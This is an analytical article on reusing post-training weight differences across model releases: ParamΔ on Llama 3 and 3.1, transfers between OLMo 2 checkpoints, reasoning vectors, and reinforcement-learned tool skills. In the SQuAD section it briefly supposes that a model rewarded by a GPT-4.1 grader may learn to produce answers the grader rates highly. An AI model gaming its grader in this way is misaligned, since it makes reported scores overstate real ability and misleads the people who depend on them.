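The GSM8K prediction is close. For IFEval, the formula's prediction is almost 14 points too low because the new base scored worse than the old one before the weight difference was added. The API-Bank prediction is 22 points off for the same reason. A base model's low score before post-training may be a poor predictor of how well it will perform once it can answer properly.

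Predicting that the transferred model will score the same as the old Instruct model works better on the published table than the researchers' formula. Across the eleven benchmarks with base-model scores, this simpler prediction is wrong by an average of 2.0 points at 8 billion weights and 1.2 at 70 billion, while the formula is wrong by 4.0 and 5.8. The old agent's score would therefore be a sensible first guess for someone moving an agent to a new release, at least when the base has changed as little as it did here.

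The formula behind the 98% contains no score from a directly trained new model. A transfer could therefore reach 98% efficiency and still lack everything the developer had added to its latest post-training, as the 8-billion-weight model mostly did on API-Bank and MATH. Cao, Wu and colleagues' abstract for *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing* on the conference's poster page describes a performance gap below 2%, which could wrongly suggest that the method nearly equals training the new base directly.

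### Similar training and a forgiving coefficient

The transfer may have worked partly because Meta trained the two Instruct models in similar ways. Cao and colleagues compared weight differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two differences point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The weight differences for Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were noticeably similar, which the researchers attribute to shared training data. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but the similarity between their weight differences was close to zero.

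This gives some support to the hypothesis behind the method, but indirectly, because Meta had changed both its post-training and its base model.

The researchers also varied the scaling coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5 when adding the Llama 3 difference to Llama 3.1. Performance changed gradually, and most of the curves they show peak near 1.0, which they take as a sign that Meta's post-training was already at about the right strength. A developer could therefore start with 1.0 and expect a reasonable result without a long search. The Chinese-LLaMA transfer was much more sensitive to the coefficient, but it involved a conflict over the language of the answers that didn't arise here, since Llama 3 and 3.1 both worked mainly in English.

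### Tool calling after more pretraining

The third situation is closer to the language experiments, except that its donor, Llama 3.1 Instruct, had received dedicated tool training. This is therefore the only case where the paper tests moving such training to a changed base and reports a tool score.

Cao and colleagues used an invented biography of a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy to make sure the model was learning something new. They continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base on the biography and then added the Llama 3.1 Instruct difference. They then asked 60 questions about the character and had Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B grade the answers using the biography as a reference. The original Instruct models got none right. Both transferred models scored 76.7%, so adding the difference had preserved most of the new knowledge and let the models use it in conversation.

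Other skills did not all survive. HumanEval, in the table below, tests short programming tasks.

| Test | 8B Instruct | 8B, pretrained further + difference | 70B Instruct | 70B, pretrained further + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Fantasy questions | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| BFCL | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| MGSM | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
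| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |

The smaller model lost 11.4 points on BFCL, while its general knowledge stayed the same and its instruction following improved slightly. An average over many benchmarks would largely hide this loss. The larger model lost 4.4 points on BFCL. The researchers didn't report API-Bank or MATH results for this experiment.

The drop is surprising because the extra pretraining was so small. The 8-billion-weight model trained for 125 steps on passages of 512 tokens, which is 64,000 tokens in total, or about half a million if each of the eight GPUs processed its own passages. The Chinese experiment used thousands of times more tokens. Without the training on the biography, adding the difference would have restored Llama 3.1 Instruct exactly, with its score of 67.9%, so the drop must come from that training or from variation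 between test runs.

Cao and colleagues call the declines slight and offer three explanations. The first is imperfect transfer efficiency, which restates the loss without explaining it. The second is variation in the evaluation setup. The two BFCL scores for Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B suggest that such variation could account for a couple of points, far less than 11. The third is that they left out annealing, a final stage of pretraining in which developers lower the learning rate towards zero, often while using high-quality data. This is more plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with annealing.

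Another possible cause is that they trained on a single short text, apparently many times. Function calls and programs require exact syntax, so a small disturbance to the weights could damage them more than ordinary conversation. Mixing code and tool calls into the training text might have helped, as English did in the Basque experiment. Comparing the result with a directly fine-tuned version of the same model would also have shown whether the transfer or the pretraining caused the problem.

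### An extension to mixture-of-experts models

Plain addition normally needs matching architectures. *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial workaround for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of an ordinary, or "dense", model contains one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which ones to use for each token.

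The researchers made such a model by "upcycling" a dense one:

1. Copy each feed-forward network of the dense base model into four identical experts, of which the router selects two per token.
2. Freeze the original weights, including one expert in each layer, and train the other three experts and the router on text in new languages.
3. Subtract the dense base model from the dense Instruct model.
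4. Add the resulting changes to the corresponding weights, using the same feed-forward change for all four experts.

The last step is possible because every expert began as a copy of the same dense network, so each has matrices of the right shape and had the same weights before the language training. The router receives no change because it has no counterpart in the dense model.

The training data was 9 billion tokens, split equally among Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali. The tests covered maths, instruction following, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation. The table gives average scores for these three languages and for four that the original models already handled well: English, Chinese, Spanish and French. "Plain addition" means the ParamΔ method applied to a dense model.

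| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, new languages | Qwen2.5 7B, original languages | Llama 3.1 8B, new languages | Llama 3.1 8B, original languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official Instruct model | 59.8 | 82.3 | 64.9 | 80.4 |
| Plain addition | 71.7 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 74.4 |
| Plain addition, twice the text | 73.0 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| Mixture of experts + difference | 75.0 | 81.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 |

The mixture-of-experts version did better than plain addition in both groups of languages, but still did worse than the official models in the original languages. It also requires a larger model. The Qwen version grows from 7.6 billion to 24.7 billion weights and uses 13.3 billion for each token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

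The finished model retains the original languages well because it contains a complete copy of the official Instruct model. The researchers froze the original weights, so adding the difference to them restores that model exactly. The finished model also has three experts per layer for the new languages, but Zhou and colleagues found that the router sent nearly all English tokens to the frozen expert. Adding the same difference to the three retrained experts was the harder part of the transfer, and the results in the new languages suggest that this worked too.

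The plain-addition rows also show that more pretraining can make a transfer worse. With twice as much pretraining text, the dense Llama model lost another 2.8 points in its original languages. Its score in the new languages also fell, from 66.9 to 64.4, slightly below that of the official Instruct model. Qwen improved in the new languages but also got worse in its original ones.

The method also works with post-training other than the official one. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen base on Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, and transferred the resulting weight difference. The mixture-of-experts model averaged 65.8 in the new languages, compared with 62.3 for plain addition and 53.9 for the dense model fine-tuned directly on Tulu 3. That dense model had no extra language pretraining, however, so its score doesn't show how well the recipient would do if fine-tuned directly. They didn't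 test tool calling, so it is unknown whether the effects of agent training would survive being copied into several experts that had since learned different things.

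## How far apart two model versions can be before transfer fails

Measuring how distance affects a transfer requires several versions with a known history and the same fine-tuning on each. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only one pair, and Meta hasn't released the checkpoints between them. Lin and colleagues instead took five published checkpoints from the pretraining of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and treated them as successive releases. Between the two latest checkpoints, a transferred weight difference worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. In the worst case, it cut the recipient's score on school maths from 65.5% to 17.3%.

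### Llama 3 and 3.1 in both directions

Before that experiment, the researchers swapped Meta's post-training between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. They call adding an older difference to a newer base "recycling" and the reverse "backporting", a software term for adapting a new feature to an old version of a program.

| Model (8B) | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
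| Llama 3 base + Llama 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

Recycling raised Llama 3.1's instruction-following score from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the official Instruct model's. Its MATH score of 29.9% stayed close to the old Instruct model's and about 20 points below the new one's, a pattern Cao and colleagues also found for this pair. Backporting, which adds the new difference to the old base, gave 44.7% on MATH, far above Llama 3 Instruct, so most of the improvement in maths came from Meta's newer post-training and little from the newer base.

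These scores come from the March 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the November 2025 conference version, Lin and colleagues report the same 46.9-point gain on IFEval and also report a 15.7-point gain on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The researchers also compared stages of post-training using Tülu 3, a series of openly post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. They subtracted the Llama 3.1 base from the Tülu model after each stage and added the difference to the Llama 3 base. The resulting model, the recipient, scored 71.8% on GSM8K with the difference from supervised fine-tuning, 81.1% once the difference included preference training, and 85.1% once it also included reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised Tülu's own GSM8K score by 3.8 points and the recipient's by 4.0, so its small effect seems to have transferred. On MATH, it added one point to Tülu's score and nothing to the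 recipient's.

An old weight difference is worth adding only if the old fine-tuned model still beats the new release. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, this raised the new model's score from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0%, four points more than the old fine-tuned model, and adding the difference lowered its score to 32.3%. There is no baseline for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 Instruct directly on these three languages.

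### Five checkpoints treated as five releases

OLMo 2's developers pretrained the model in two stages. The first used general web text. In the second, called mid-training, they switched to high-quality web text and specialised data meant to improve science and maths. The five checkpoints cover both stages:

| Checkpoint | Position in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 steps into the first stage |
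| 2 | 600,000 steps into the first stage |
| 3 | End of the first stage, after 929,000 steps |
| 4 | 6,000 steps into mid-training |
| 5 | End of mid-training, after 12,000 steps |

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint with the same settings on the same 220,000 maths examples from the Tülu 3 training data. Each run took 30,000 steps of eight examples, slightly more than one pass through the data. They then computed the five weight differences and added each one to the other four checkpoints, with a scaling coefficient of 1 and no further training. Only the base changes across these 20 transfers, so a weak result can't be due to an outdated recipe, as it could with the Llama models.

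The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. Each column is a recipient.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + difference from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + difference from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + difference from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + difference from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
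| + difference from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The best result came from adding to checkpoint 5 the weight difference from fine-tuning checkpoint 4. This scored 77.1%, against 65.5% without the addition and 75.5% after direct fine-tuning. The lead over direct fine-tuning is about 21 questions on a test of some 1,300, which could be chance, but the transfer scored no worse. Someone who had already fine-tuned checkpoint 4 could have skipped fine-tuning checkpoint 5.

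When checkpoint 4 received the weight difference produced by fine-tuning checkpoint 1 on maths, the share of problems it solved fell from 64.5% to 27.5%. The same fine-tuning had raised checkpoint 1 from 13.2% to 45.1%, so the training itself worked.

No transfer to checkpoint 1 came close to the 45.1% that direct fine-tuning reached. The best, which used the weight difference from checkpoint 2, scored 19.0%. That recovered 5.8 of the 31.9 points that direct fine-tuning gained, or 18%. The best of the other transfers within the first stage, from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, recovered only 43%.

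Results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, are similar for the late checkpoints. Checkpoint 5 scored 34.2% with the difference from checkpoint 4, 16.6% without it, and 33.0% after direct fine-tuning. But the severe damage didn't recur, and checkpoint 4 improved from 11.6% to 19.2% with the difference from checkpoint 1. A likely reason is that the GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples while the MATH500 prompts contained none. Without examples, a plain base model may lose more points for badly formatted answers, and even a poorly fitting difference could help with formatting.

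### The break where mid-training begins

Transfers among checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 generally improved GSM8K scores, as did transfers between 4 and 5. Most transfers between these two groups either didn't help or lowered scores. The developers changed the training data between checkpoints 3 and 4.

The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to whether a transfer will work. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are 6,000 steps apart, as are checkpoints 4 and 5. Yet the weight difference from checkpoint 3 recovered only 37% of the available gain on checkpoint 4, while the weight difference from checkpoint 4 recovered all of it on checkpoint 5. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, and the transfer between them recovered 43%.

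The first 6,000 steps of mid-training, less than 1% of all steps to that point, raised the plain model's GSM8K score from 24.4% to 64.5%. The model evidently learned much of what earlier checkpoints had learned from the maths fine-tuning. The two Llama bases, by contrast, differ by only one or two points on the three tests in the table above. A large jump in a new base model's score may mean that old fine-tuning in the same subject no longer transfers well, though one training run can't establish that as a rule.

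Transfer across the break also depends on direction. In the forward direction, the weight difference from checkpoint 3 improved both later checkpoints, by 4.1 and 4.8 points, while those from checkpoints 1 and 2 lowered their scores by between 37 and 48 points. In the backward direction, the differences from checkpoints 4 and 5 never helped, but the largest loss was 3.4 points, partly because a model scoring 13% or 19% has little room to fall. Reusing old agent training on new releases requires forward transfer, which produced both the useful transfers across the break and the worst failures.

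Some training does transfer backward across the break. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues added the weight difference from all of OLMo 2's official post-training, which started from the finished base model, to checkpoint 3. Instruction following on IFEval rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, compared with 75.6% for the official Instruct model. GSM8K rose from 24.4% to 40.2%, whereas the maths-only difference from checkpoint 5 had left it at 24.0%. The official post-training was broader and had several stages, but the researchers don't explain why its effects transferred when those of the maths training didn't. Instruction following may depend less than maths problem-solving on what mid-training added.

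There was still a limit to how weak the checkpoint could be. A much weaker one, which scored 25.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing, gained almost nothing from the same post-training. Its IFEval score rose only from 12.2% to 13.3%, and its MMLU score fell to 1.4%, probably because it stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the maths experiment that stronger recipients make better use of a transferred difference and that transfer works best between models close in weight space. The five checkpoints can't separate these two effects, because the strongest two are also only 6,000 steps apart and on the same side of the break. A transfer between two checkpoints 6,000 steps apart in the middle of the first stage would be a good test. If it recovered most of the available gain, distance would matter more than strength.

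### Linear mode connectivity

The researchers explain the closeness effect by linear mode connectivity, or "a low-loss linear path" between two models, in the words of Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* For models A and B, the points on the straight line between them are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ(A) + αθ(B), with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0 this is model A, with α = 1 it is model B, and with α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. If L is the loss, a common way to measure the height of any hump along the way is

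barrier = the largest value of L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ(A)) + αL(θ(B))]

Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Wolfe explains in *Model Merging* that this is easy to test by interpolating between the weights and checking that the training and test loss stay constant along the line.

The preprint reports no direct test of connectivity. Lin and colleagues inferred it from which transfers succeeded and which failed. They nevertheless write in the abstract that the controlled experiments "reveal" it, and they make the same claim in the conference abstract. It is circular to infer connectivity from the pattern of transfers and then use it to explain that pattern. The checkpoints are public, so anyone could measure the loss between checkpoints 3 and 4 and between checkpoints 4 and 5 without training anything.

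Even measuring the barrier between the two bases might not show whether transfer will work, because the transferred model doesn't lie on the line between them. In the two-weight example from the first section, the old base is at (2.0, 1.0), its fine-tuned version at (2.5, 0.8) and the new base at (2.2, 1.1). The transferred model is at (2.7, 0.9), the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Low loss along the side between the two bases is little evidence of low loss at that corner. The barrier also depends on which loss is measured. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines connectivity between two models "on a task", so a pair of checkpoints could be connected for predicting web text but not for solving maths problems.

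### Why a difference works mainly near where training produced it

A simpler argument comes from calculus. Training lowers the loss by following the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that, after one pass over the data with this method, the weight difference is exactly

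Δ = −η g(old)

where g(old) is the gradient at the old base model and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. After several passes the equality is only approximate, with an error that the paper bounds for feed-forward networks.

Now add this Δ to a new base. For a small change, the effect on the new model's loss is approximately the dot product of its own gradient with Δ, meaning that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

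change in loss ≈ g(new) · Δ = −η g(new) · g(old)

If the two bases are identical, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, which is positive, so the loss falls. If the gradients are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and the addition has almost no first-order effect on the loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the loss rises.

The two-weight difference Δ = (+0.5, −0.2) illustrates this. If the gradient at the new base is (−0.4, 0.3), its dot product with Δ is −0.20 − 0.06 = −0.26, so adding Δ lowers the loss. If further pretraining has instead left the new base with a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the dot product is 0.15 − 0.02 = +0.13, and adding Δ raises the loss.

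How much the gradient changes between the bases depends on both the distance and the curvature of the loss:

g(new) ≈ g(old) + H × [θ(new base) − θ(old base)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. As long as the second part is small, the old training update still points in a direction that lowers the new model's loss. The second part becomes large if a developer changes the weights a lot, or changes them a little in directions where the loss curves sharply. This would explain why 6,000 steps on a new kind of data can affect transfer more than 300,000 steps on the old kind.

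Explaining the asymmetry requires the next term in the approximation, ½ Δ · HΔ, with H measured at the recipient. The first-order formula isn't enough, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either direction. Where the loss curves upward, the second-order term raises the loss, and it grows with the square of the difference. Early checkpoints had much more to learn from the maths data, so their weight differences may also have been larger. Checkpoint 4 had already learned much of the same material, so adding such a difference to it would lower the loss only slightly through the first-order term and raise it substantially through the second. Lin and colleagues don't report the sizes of the differences, which would help to check this.

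The researchers tested only the full weight difference, so a smaller scaling coefficient might have prevented some of the large losses. Halving the coefficient halves the first-order effect but cuts the second-order harm to a quarter.

This approximation is a rough guide to real fine-tuning. It gets less accurate as the weight changes get larger, and the OLMo runs took 30,000 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. It also predicts loss, whereas the tests count correct answers. Still, it also applies to low-rank adapters, and *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* reports in its abstract that reusing old adapters on updated bases causes substantial performance losses.

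### Fine-tuning again after the addition

A model produced by a failed transfer can still be a good starting point for further training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all 20 combinations of checkpoint and weight difference on the same maths data, following the original procedure. The table shows the GSM8K results for checkpoint 5.

| Difference added to checkpoint 5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
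|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Adding the difference from checkpoint 1 had lowered the model's score by 46 points, yet after fine-tuning it scored 78.6%, three points more than the model that started without an added difference. (The preprint's text gives the lowered score as 10.6%, but the tables give 19.6%.) The model with the highest starting score, 77.1%, had the lowest final score of the four. So a transferred model's immediate score is a poor guide to its score after more training, and the damage must be fairly easy to undo.

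All 20 combinations ended with a higher GSM8K score than direct fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, and 17 ended with a higher MATH500 score. To see whether the extra maths training harmed other abilities, the researchers added the weight difference from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, fine-tuned the result, and tested it on three sets of questions that weren't in the training data. It scored 28.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 26.2% for direct fine-tuning. On maths problems with tables it scored 46.4% against 48.5%, and on simple word problems 82.1% against 81.8%. None of these gaps is large enough to favour either method.

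Part of the advantage may come from extra training. Each combined model benefited from two fine-tuning runs on the same examples, one on the donor and one on the recipient, while the direct baseline had only one. The preprint doesn't include a baseline fine-tuned for twice as long. Its training curves show the combined models improving faster and reaching a higher peak than the plain ones, so a developer could probably stop early and use less compute. The final scores in the table don't demonstrate that reduction in compute, because those runs followed the same procedure as ordinary fine-tuning.

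The researchers then turned the idea into a routine for a model that gets regular updates:

1. Fine-tune the first version and compute the weight difference.
2. Add that difference to the next base model and fine-tune the result.
3. Subtract the new base model from this fine-tuned model to get an updated difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later version.

The updated difference contains the effects of all the earlier rounds. The researchers compared this approach with a one-round method, in which they took the difference from ordinary fine-tuning of the preceding version, added it to the new version and fine-tuned once more.

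| GSM8K score | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| One-round method | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Iterative method | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

At checkpoint 3, carrying the earlier rounds forward added 4.3 points over the one-round method. After mid-training began, the two methods were practically equal. By checkpoint 5, the iterative model had the accumulated effect of five fine-tuning runs and scored 0.3 points more than a model with two. Errors showed no sign of building up from version to version, which matters for maintaining an agent through many releases, but the test covered only five checkpoints of one small model.

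Both methods need the training data and a new training run for every release. Someone who has only downloaded a weight difference can add it to a new base but can't use either method to repair a poor fit. Repairing an agent trained by reinforcement learning would also require the practice tasks, working tools and a program to grade the attempts. Maths fine-tuning needs only a file of worked answers. The preprint has no experiment in which a model calls a tool.

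## Moving tool-use skills learned by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is usually the hardest part of agent training to repeat, because the model has to attempt each task many times in a working environment. An ordinary weight difference combines the effects of reinforcement learning with those of supervised fine-tuning. Since 2025, several teams have tried to isolate the reinforcement learning contribution and add only that to another model. In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a model to use film-related tools, then added the resulting weight difference to a second model. This raised the second model's average success in 20 other tool categories from 21.9% to 32.2%. However, the second model was a lightly retrained copy of the first model's starting point, not a newer release.

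### Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning

An earlier attempt dealt with maths. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public models that shared the same Qwen2.5 starting point and had trained on the same GSM8K problems. One had learned by imitating worked solutions. The other had learned through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers subtracted one from the other:

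reasoning difference = θ(reinforcement learning) − θ(supervised)

They expected the subtraction to cancel whatever both models had learned from the dataset and leave the improvement in reasoning. They then added the result, with a coefficient of 1, to the official Qwen2.5 Instruct model of the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult logic and language puzzles. "Prompt" means the researchers also told the model to think step by step.

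| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Instruct | 45.1 | 54.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B + difference | 47.7 | 57.1 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B + difference + prompt | 50.0 | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 55.3 | 76.8 | 27.3 |
| 7B + difference | 58.9 | 79.3 | 28.2 |
| 7B + difference + prompt | 60.3 | 80.5 | 28.7 |

The headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model, include the effect of the prompt, which the unmodified Instruct model ran without. Of those 4.9 points, only 2.6 clearly come from the added weights, or about 34 of 1,300 questions in a single run. The smaller model's gain on BIG-Bench Hard is much larger, but the 7-billion-weight model gained only 0.9 points there. The smaller model may have started giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

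Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the difference from the smaller Instruct model, which lowered the model's GSM8K score to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the difference contains reasoning ability, but the modest gains from addition are better evidence because a model is easier to damage than to improve. The recipient models met the usual conditions for plain addition and shared the donors' pretrained checkpoint.

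### Training in sequence

Tang and colleagues wanted to teach a model new documents efficiently. Supervised training on the documents taught the model the facts, but it often failed to use them. Reinforcement learning fixed this but took too long to repeat for every new document, so they tried to do it once and reuse the result.

They changed how the difference is extracted. Write b for the weight change from supervised training and r for the change from reinforcement learning. If two models start from θ and train separately, subtracting them gives

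(θ + r) − (θ + b) = r − b

which removes a supervised change that the reinforcement-trained model never received. Tang and colleagues describe the method of Zbeeb and colleagues this way, although the earlier paper at one point calls its GRPO model "further trained", which could mean that it came after the supervised one. Training in sequence avoids the problem:

(θ + b + r) − (θ + b) = r

The full procedure, which they call Parametric Skill Transfer, has five steps:

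1. Fine-tune the model on documents from a source domain.
2. Continue with reinforcement learning on tasks from that domain.
3. Subtract the model from step 1 from the model from step 2.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on documents from the target domain.
5. Add the difference from step 3, with a coefficient of 1.

A difference extracted this way might work only with the facts in the source documents. To prevent this, the researchers split the source material into batches and repeated the extraction on each, so that the skill had to keep working as the facts changed. In each round they fine-tuned the original model on a new batch, added the difference from the previous round, ran more reinforcement learning, and then subtracted the weights of the newly fine-tuned model.

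The refinement was tested on SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions. The model had to learn the passages in training and then answer the questions without seeing the passages. The columns show how many passages it learned at once, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Source of the added difference | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
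| One round, 50 documents | 50.8 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| One round, 100 documents | 49.9 | 58.3 | 47.1 |
| Two rounds, 50 documents each | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

Doubling the documents within one round didn't help, but splitting them into two rounds added six points when the model learned a single passage. With 200 passages, the second round made no real difference. GPT-4.1 supplied the reward during training and graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. In a further test on longer documents, with the number of source documents fixed at ten, five rounds of two scored 45.3%, one round of ten scored 42.9%, and ten rounds of one scored 42.1%. Ten rounds of one probably scored lowest because a single document gives too narrow a set of tasks to learn from.

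### From film tools to 20 other categories

The tool experiment used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 APIs (interfaces through which a program requests data or services) in 50 categories. Tang and colleagues gave the model only the names of the APIs, so it had to rely on its training for what each one did and which parameters it needed. They did this because a real agent may have thousands of APIs available, and putting all the documentation in its prompt would be slow and expensive.

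Training started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used Movies as the only source category. In the supervised stage, the model trained on the API descriptions, plain-language versions of them, and questions and answers about them. It also trained on the first steps of example sessions to learn the pattern of writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. Reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm followed. GPT-4o-mini generated plausible responses to the model's calls in place of real services. The reward combined correct formatting, calls that ran successfully and GPT-4.1's judgement of whether the model had met the user's request.

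The researchers fine-tuned the original model on documentation for the target categories and added the weight difference learned from Movies. These categories were "unseen" only in reinforcement learning, since the model had been trained on their API documentation. The test requests came from StableToolBench, a version of the benchmark built for more repeatable results, and each needed one tool or several from the same category.

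Average success over three runs rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in all 20 categories. It rose from 0% to 16.7% in Advertising and from 0% to 11.1% in SMS. Each category may have only a handful of requests, so the average and the consistent direction are more informative than any single category.

In one example, a user asks for download links for an Instagram post and a reel, and the API replies that the account is private. Without the added weight difference, the model calls a nonexistent tool named "newapi", tries two more invalid tool names and finally attributes the failure to the downloader. With the difference, it identifies the problem, tries the reel, gets the same reply and tells the user that the account must be public. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that agentic reinforcement learning helped most with recovering from errors. The example suggests that some of this benefit can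 transfer, but it was chosen to illustrate the method.

The sessions are also short. In the Instagram example, the model without the weight difference reaches its limit after four tool calls. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since supervised training covered only the opening steps of a session and the reward favoured correct format throughout. Even with the weight difference, the model failed about two-thirds of requests.

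### Comparison with training on the target

The paper compares the transfer with reinforcement learning on the target only for documents, not for tools. LooGLE's documents average more than 21,000 tokens, and the model again had to answer questions from memory. Adding the difference raised accuracy from 30.1% to 38.1% over 50 test documents. Tang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on each of the first ten, using eight A100 GPUs.

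| Method | Accuracy (%) | Reinforcement learning per target document |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 32.9 | none |
| + 25 steps on the target | 38.2 | 33 minutes |
| + 50 steps on the target | 41.2 | 52 minutes |
| + 75 steps on the target | 44.0 | 72 minutes |
| + 100 steps on the target | 46.2 | 91 minutes |
| + difference from source documents | 44.6 | none |

The transfer gained 11.7 points, or 88% of the 13.3 points gained by 100 steps of direct training. It saved about 12 GPU-hours per document, not counting the one-time training on the source. Direct training was still improving by about two points every 25 steps when it stopped, so its final advantage could be larger. The ten documents also favoured the transfer, which gained 11.7 points on them but only 8.0 over all 50.

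The order of the steps mattered. Adding the difference first and then training the model on the target documents gave 36.5% accuracy, eight points lower than adding it last. Fine-tuning the reinforcement-trained model itself on the target documents gave 30.3%, lower than with no skill transfer at all. In the Chinese Llama 2 experiments, later language training similarly weakened chat behaviour. Someone adding agent training to a finished release would at least be using the better order, because the developer's training comes first.

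### What near-zero similarity proves

Tang and colleagues argue that addition works because supervised training and reinforcement learning change a model in nearly orthogonal directions. They trained a model on five LooGLE documents with one method and then the other, and computed the cosine similarity between the two changes in each weight matrix. The average was −0.0018 on LooGLE, −0.0019 on SQuAD, and −0.0020 on ToolBench, where the algorithm and reward were different.

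A value this close to zero means little by itself, because two unrelated random lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is 0.0003 for a matrix with 10 million entries. The paper therefore also compares changes of the same kind. Supervised training on source and target documents produced changes with a similarity of 0.031, and reinforcement learning on the two sets produced 0.026. Both are more than ten times the near-zero value, so that value isn't only a side effect of comparing long lists. But 0.031 is still very small, so the paper's description "markedly correlated" is generous.

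The similarity of 0.026 is also hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of why transfer works, Lin and colleagues' assumption that the same training would change the old and new models in roughly the same way. Here, reinforcement learning changed the source and target models in almost unrelated directions, yet on LooGLE the source's change gave the target most of the benefit of its own training. Perhaps most entries in each change are unimportant, and the useful parts are small and shared. If so, a low similarity between two whole weight differences doesn't rule out a successful transfer.

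The researchers also offer a mathematical argument. Let A be the supervised change to a weight matrix and B the change from reinforcement learning. For an input x (a row of numbers), they add xA and xB to the layer's output. If the inputs average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, then

average of (xA) · (xB) = σ² × ⟨A, B⟩

where σ² is the variance of each input and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. When that sum is near zero, the two additions don't overlap on average.

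Real inputs may not vary so evenly, in which case orthogonal weight changes can affect the output in the same way. For example, a layer might have two inputs and one output. Supervised training adds 1 to the first weight, and reinforcement learning adds 1 to the second. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the two inputs are always equal, both changes add the same amount to the output.

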